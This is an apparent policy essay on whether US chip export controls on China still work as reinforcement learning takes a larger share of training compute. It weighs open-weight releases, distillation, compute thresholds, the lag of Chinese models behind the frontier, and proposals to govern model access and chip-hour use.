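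If all four premises are true, denying chips keeps the country behind. Open release undermines the last premise, because a developer elsewhere can do the training and publish the weights. The growth of RL mainly affects the claim about a single pretraining run. If RL takes 50% of the compute, a developer can divide that half between sites and move part of it to chips with slow arithmetic. That also weakens the claim that a country without restricted chips can't do the work. Better algorithms are a separate problem for denial, because over time they lower the compute needed for any fixed capability, whatever the RL share.

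If pretraining no longer dominates, the argument for denying chips can still rest on the broader premise that training as a whole takes more chips than the rival country has. But the policy then has to achieve more. When one huge training run was decisive, the government only had to keep a rival from assembling a single large cluster of closely linked chips. Under the broader premise, it has to limit the rival's total supply, including chips that are scattered, rented or good only for inference.

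### Matching a model at three RL shares

The table shows how many units of restricted chip time a rival must supply itself to match a model whose training took 100 units of chip time. The second figure in a cell applies if the rival can move all rollouts and grading to unrestricted chips. Rollouts and grading made up 56.5% of Xiaomi's RL cost.

| RL share | No release | Base-only release | Final release |
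|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100, or 97 | 5, or 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 100, or 72 | 50, or 22 | 0 |
| 85% | 100, or 52 | 85, or 37 | 0 |

After a final release, denying chips can't stop the rival from matching the model, whatever the RL share, because the rival can skip the training and needs chips only to run the model. If the developer releases nothing, the rival has to do all the training itself. At an RL share of 85%, it could do almost half of that work on other chips if it had enough of them.

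The RL share of compute matters most when a developer releases only the base model. Denying chips achieves almost nothing when that share is 5%, but regains most of its effect at 85%, because the developer could then publish a useful base model without releasing the results of most of the compute.

The documented open models are much closer to the top row than to the bottom one. If Xiaomi had published only a base model of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a downloader would have had to supply between 8 and 18 units. Xiaomi instead published the finished model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Such releases give a rival another way to get the capability, so the premise that it has none fails, and would have failed even if the developer had done no RL.

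The figures for base-only release and no release are also upper limits, because a rival that can pay to use the finished model could train on its answers instead of repeating all the RL. After a base-only release, such a rival might need to supply far fewer than 85 units.

### Improving on a free model

A rival that only wants to match a published model is in a different position from one that wants to surpass it. Suppose pretraining stays at 100 units while RL grows, and the rival plans to continue the released model's RL until the total is ten times the original amount.

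| RL share of the released model | Compute handed over by a final release | Further compute for ten times the RL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105 | 47 |
| 50% | 200 | 900 |
| 85% | 667 | 5,100 |

When RL's share of training compute rises from 5% to 85%, a release hands over more than six times as much spent compute, but the recipient needs more than a hundred times as much compute for the next tenfold increase in RL. At 5% (top row), a rival with few chips could take a free model and overtake its developer with less than half the developer's original compute. At 85% (bottom row), it would need almost eight times the original compute.

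The recipient could also improve the model without a tenfold increase in RL, by finding better tasks, returning to pretraining or using a more efficient method, and RL might already be near its ceiling. The original developer faces the same steep compute requirement, so the outcome depends on which of the two has the chips to meet it. As RL grows, a free model therefore becomes more useful to a laboratory that wants to catch up and less useful, relative to the remaining work, to one that wants to lead.

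The laboratory with the most chips can also narrow its own advantage by releasing its models. If it released every finished model, its rivals could stay one release behind without doing any training.

### The open-weight paradox

Critics of the chip controls describe an "open-weight paradox," in which the United States restricts the chips that train models but lets anyone export the published weights. The paradox was sharpest when the best open models were American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare open and closed models. It found that Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, only 71 days after a closed model first reached the same level.

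The direction has since changed. On 3 December 2026 the best open model on that index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. A Chinese laboratory that can download Kimi doesn't need Ergo to reach Ergo's level, so the American release saves it little replacement compute. Ergo might still suit a particular purpose better or contain ideas worth copying, but American open releases currently do little to offset the chip controls on China.

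They can still undo it for others, such as a government under an arms embargo that has never trained anything comparable.

Open release also means that the controls would have to stop even the best-supplied Chinese laboratory from training a model. If one laboratory gets enough chips through licences, rentals or smuggling and publishes its model, every other Chinese laboratory can skip the same training. RL's growth makes it harder to stop the best-supplied laboratory if it lets that laboratory use a mixture of chips, but easier if it increases the total compute needed.

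### Amodei's case for denial

Amodei made the fullest case for denying chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. He argued that the controls had become more important, while many people took R1 as proof that they had failed.

The argument is that when a new method halves the cost of reaching a given level of ability, developers in practice spend as much as before, or more, on a better model, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips at the frontier. Amodei guessed that the cost of a fixed level of ability was falling about fourfold a year and thought DeepSeek-V3 was roughly on that trend or behind it.

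R1 was consistent with the same account because RL was new. Every company was still spending little on it, and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point", when several companies with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. He said it would soon pass as companies raised RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

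This is close to a move from the top row of the second table to the bottom row. For open-weight models, the change has been slower than Amodei expected. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero would have cost about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Xiaomi's main RL run, 20 months later, cost $2.62 million, which is about 13 times as much but still far below hundreds of millions. The prediction therefore doesn't fit Xiaomi's model, which has the best-documented RL budget of any open model. It could still be right about the frontier, because Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and the leading closed models may have had far larger RL budgets.

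Amodei also distinguished between tens of thousands of chips and millions. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (a family that includes the H100, H800 and H20), which Amodei thought was within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had. He argued that the controls were never meant to stop a purchase of that size, which would cost about $1 billion. But he thought $100 billion of spending would be hard to hide, and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

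SemiAnalysis's later estimate, which implies that the equivalent of about a million H100s has reached China, makes that distinction harder to maintain. But many companies share those chips, and Amodei was writing about building AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China couldn't get that many chips, the United States and its allies might hold a lead that AI would help them extend.

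In July 2026, as US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei opposing such bans. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger didn't depend on whether the models were open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services.

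This version of the argument survives open release better than the four premises do. It requires only that China can't go beyond the American frontier without American chips, even if China can get capabilities that others have published. As long as American laboratories don't release their best weights, China can't pass that frontier just by downloading a model. If RL takes a lot of compute, it would also be harder for China to pass the frontier by training an open model further.

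The argument's weak point is the belief that compute decides who leads. Amodei writes that, because of scaling laws, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But a scaling law relates compute to performance for a given method, so it doesn't rule out a laboratory with fewer chips finding a better method and keeping it secret. Having more chips makes such discoveries more likely, because laboratories spend several times as much on computing for research as on final training runs, but having fewer doesn't prevent them.

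Amodei also accepts that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would normally allow, and so partly evade the bans. He writes that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. In the same month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported the accusation but found no evidence that K3 had learned from Anthropic's Mythos.

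If distillation works as well as Amodei says, withholding chips is not enough unless the United States also stops Chinese laboratories from collecting large numbers of answers from American models. This is why his statement calls for a crackdown on both distillation and smuggling.

### Whether denial fails or backfires

Critics of the controls argue that denying chips can't achieve its purpose, or that it makes things worse. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with limited computing were learning to use it more efficiently. It added that overly broad controls cost American companies sales while doing little for American leadership.

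RL adds some support to this argument because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, which leaves engineers more room for improvement. Doubling the utilisation of Xiaomi's RL run would help as much as doubling the number of chips, and the run would still be far from any physical limit. A shortage of chips gives a laboratory more reason to look for these improvements.

But a saving helps a rival catch up only if the leader doesn't adopt it too. Chinese laboratories have published many of their methods, and Amodei expected both American and Chinese companies to use DeepSeek's. He also denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, arguing that the company wasn't much shorter of chips than its American competitors. If he is right, DeepSeek's efficiency is weak evidence that denial backfires, and its success is weak evidence that denial fails, because the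 controls had not yet kept many chips from the company.

Other critics, cited in The Decoder's report on Amodei's July statement, expect denying chips to China to help its own chip industry grow. The shift toward RL adds to this concern. As rollouts make up more of a model's training, the market grows for chips that aren't good enough for pretraining, and their makers have more money to improve them.

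It's less clear that selling American chips would prevent this. Beijing has held back purchases of American chips, so Chinese chipmakers would have a protected market even if the United States lifted its controls.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A run that takes one month on Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. This gap supports denying chips when one site has to do the whole run, but it matters less for RL because several sites could split the rollouts between them.

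Just Security's commentary falls between the two camps. It doubts that controls can decide who leads in AI, but accepts that they still impose real costs, particularly on the equipment for making advanced chips, and preserve leverage over the most important points in the supply chain.

Khawam also argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only at the right "chokepoints". The four premises rule out the published file as a chokepoint. A government can still restrict the chips needed to run or improve the model, the machines needed to make those chips, and access to models whose weights remain private. The growth of RL increases the number of chips needed to improve a model. It also tends to increase the number needed to run one, because models trained with more RL often write longer answers.

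### How far behind open and Chinese models are

If denying China chips works, Chinese models should trail American ones, and they do. The best closed models are American and the best open models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

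Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months on Epoch AI's capability index. Mozilla's own fit to METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete gives about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, where the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

According to Mozilla, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. In June, Dborin (2026) ran a similar calculation in *Prediction* on an Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that day, though on a different index from the same firm.

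Dborin had warned against believing the result. Across 18 benchmarks, the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that such comparisons mislead partly because a benchmark reflects the period when it was designed, so a single set of tests can't fairly compare models from different periods.

A lag of three to seven months is therefore fairly well established, but we don't know what causes it. American rules let Amazon buy any chip it likes, yet Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. A company can trail because it started late, chose a smaller model, hired fewer specialists or put its best people on something else, and the same reasons could explain why Moonshot and its Chinese competitors are behind.

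DeepSeek's early models are another example. Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He also thought the company was not substantially more resource-constrained than American labs. On his account, then, denying chips explains little of that lag.

A short lag doesn't prove that denial has failed, either. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories might have been level or ahead. Distillation could also hide much of the controls' effect by bringing a laboratory closer to the frontier than its own chips would allow. All these measures compare public models, so American laboratories' private models may be further ahead.

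There is also no clear sign that the shift toward RL has changed the gap. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in July 2024, before o1 made RL a major stage of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and most of the models in between were further behind. Five or six releases by companies with different goals are too few to separate the effect of RL from that of other factors.

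One could learn more by checking whether laboratories with better access to chips improved faster than otherwise similar ones, or whether the gap changed after the controls changed. Both comparisons are difficult because months or years pass between buying chips and finishing a model, and laboratories don't publish how many chips they have. Developers' own explanations are the most direct evidence available. DeepSeek attributes one of V3.2's weaknesses, its narrow general knowledge, to a shortage of compute. This is a weakness in pretraining, which suggests that pretraining compute still mattered despite the growth of RL.

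### Claude models below 10^26 operations

The premise that leading capability takes very large compute also came into dispute in late 2026. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, which would be roughly 10^27 operations.

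Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected progress to speed up as AI took on more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs grew little. He also expected computing to remain an important foundation for AI research.

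backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One of these, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs much less compute than expected, smaller clusters outside the monitoring could exploit the same advances. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so any pause could not last as long.

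Nesov, who thinks the strongest models may have used more, replied that the relevant measure is the compute needed for the dangerous capabilities. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods discovered since then make training three times as efficient, someone using those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Even if these outsider's guesses are wrong, the most capable models may still exceed a limit that most models stay under.

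For chip denial, the better measure is how long a laboratory with a limited supply of chips would take to complete a run of 10^26 operations. At 30% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H200s would take about 13 months and 100,000 would take about 39 days. Eight-bit arithmetic could halve both times. ByteDance had received roughly 10,000 H200s by August 2026, and Washington had cleared it to buy roughly 100,000. Even for a run of this size, the number of chips delivered determines whether the project is practical or the field would overtake it before it finished.

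RL makes the operation count an even less reliable guide to how many chips a model needed. If half of the 10^26 operations were RL, running at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, the job would take three times as much chip time as if it were all pretraining. The laboratory with 10,000 H200s would need more than three years. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may therefore still have needed many chips, and the higher its RL share, the more chip time it may have taken. Some of the work could run on chips other than H200s, which would help a laboratory that had them.

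A rival also couldn't assume that 10^26 operations would be enough. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, so a developer without its methods might need several times as much compute. The disclosed figure also covers only final training, not the experiments that produced those methods. The figure is a serious problem for anyone who expected every dangerous model to require an enormous, conspicuous training run, but less of a problem for a policy that limits a country's total supply of chips, because experiments and widespread use of a model also require chips.

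### Controlling access instead of chips

The United States tried a different kind of control on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Lawfare reports that the department cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

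The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this letter was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the law is unsettled on whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives an answer. The department lifted the restrictions by 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

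The argument for denying chips assumes that a country can't get a capability in another way. A control on access can support that assumption by stopping foreigners from using a closed model or training their own models on its answers. It works equally well whatever RL's share of training compute, because the developer keeps the results of both pretraining and RL on its own servers. But in June such a control also cut off every American customer, and a company can't apply a similar control to weights it has already published.

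Competitors filled some of the gap immediately. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that any company, anywhere, could run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. These models didn't have to match Fable 5 to attract customers who had just lost access to it.

### Governing more than pretraining

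Some proposals would drop the focus on one large training run entirely. The reasoning is that a developer can now improve a model through RL, distillation, better data or more computing power when the model is used, and a rule that measures only pretraining would miss these improvements.

McCandlish wants regulation to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of the model's training run. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. McCandlish accepts that this could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it would bring more Claude models under the rules. Sacks objected that so low a threshold would burden smaller companies and favour rich ones. His concern about costs doesn't depend on his comparison with 10^27, which no longer fits most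 Claude models because they used more compute than the proposed threshold, but less than ten times as much.

Amodei would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. Applying such a rule wouldn't require knowing how the developer had divided its compute. He admits that the testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

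Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all the work its chips do and publish a summary. The log would measure work in chip-hours and include details such as the type of work, the kind of chip and the model involved. In their example, limits reduce the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and serving customers then takes 51%.

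Counting chip-hours avoids the main way that counting operations understates RL. It would also include failed runs and experiments, which estimates of a final model's training leave out. Verifying the count is harder. Dean and Larsen think their basic method couldn't reliably confirm a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise what their chips were doing. They believe further auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then.

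None of these measures can replace chip denial against a country that refuses to cooperate. An American regulator can test a model or inspect a log only if the developer is in its jurisdiction or has agreed to the inspection, but it doesn't need the buyer's consent to refuse to license a chip. However, a test before release could help stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model it trained on legally bought chips, which chip denial cannot do.
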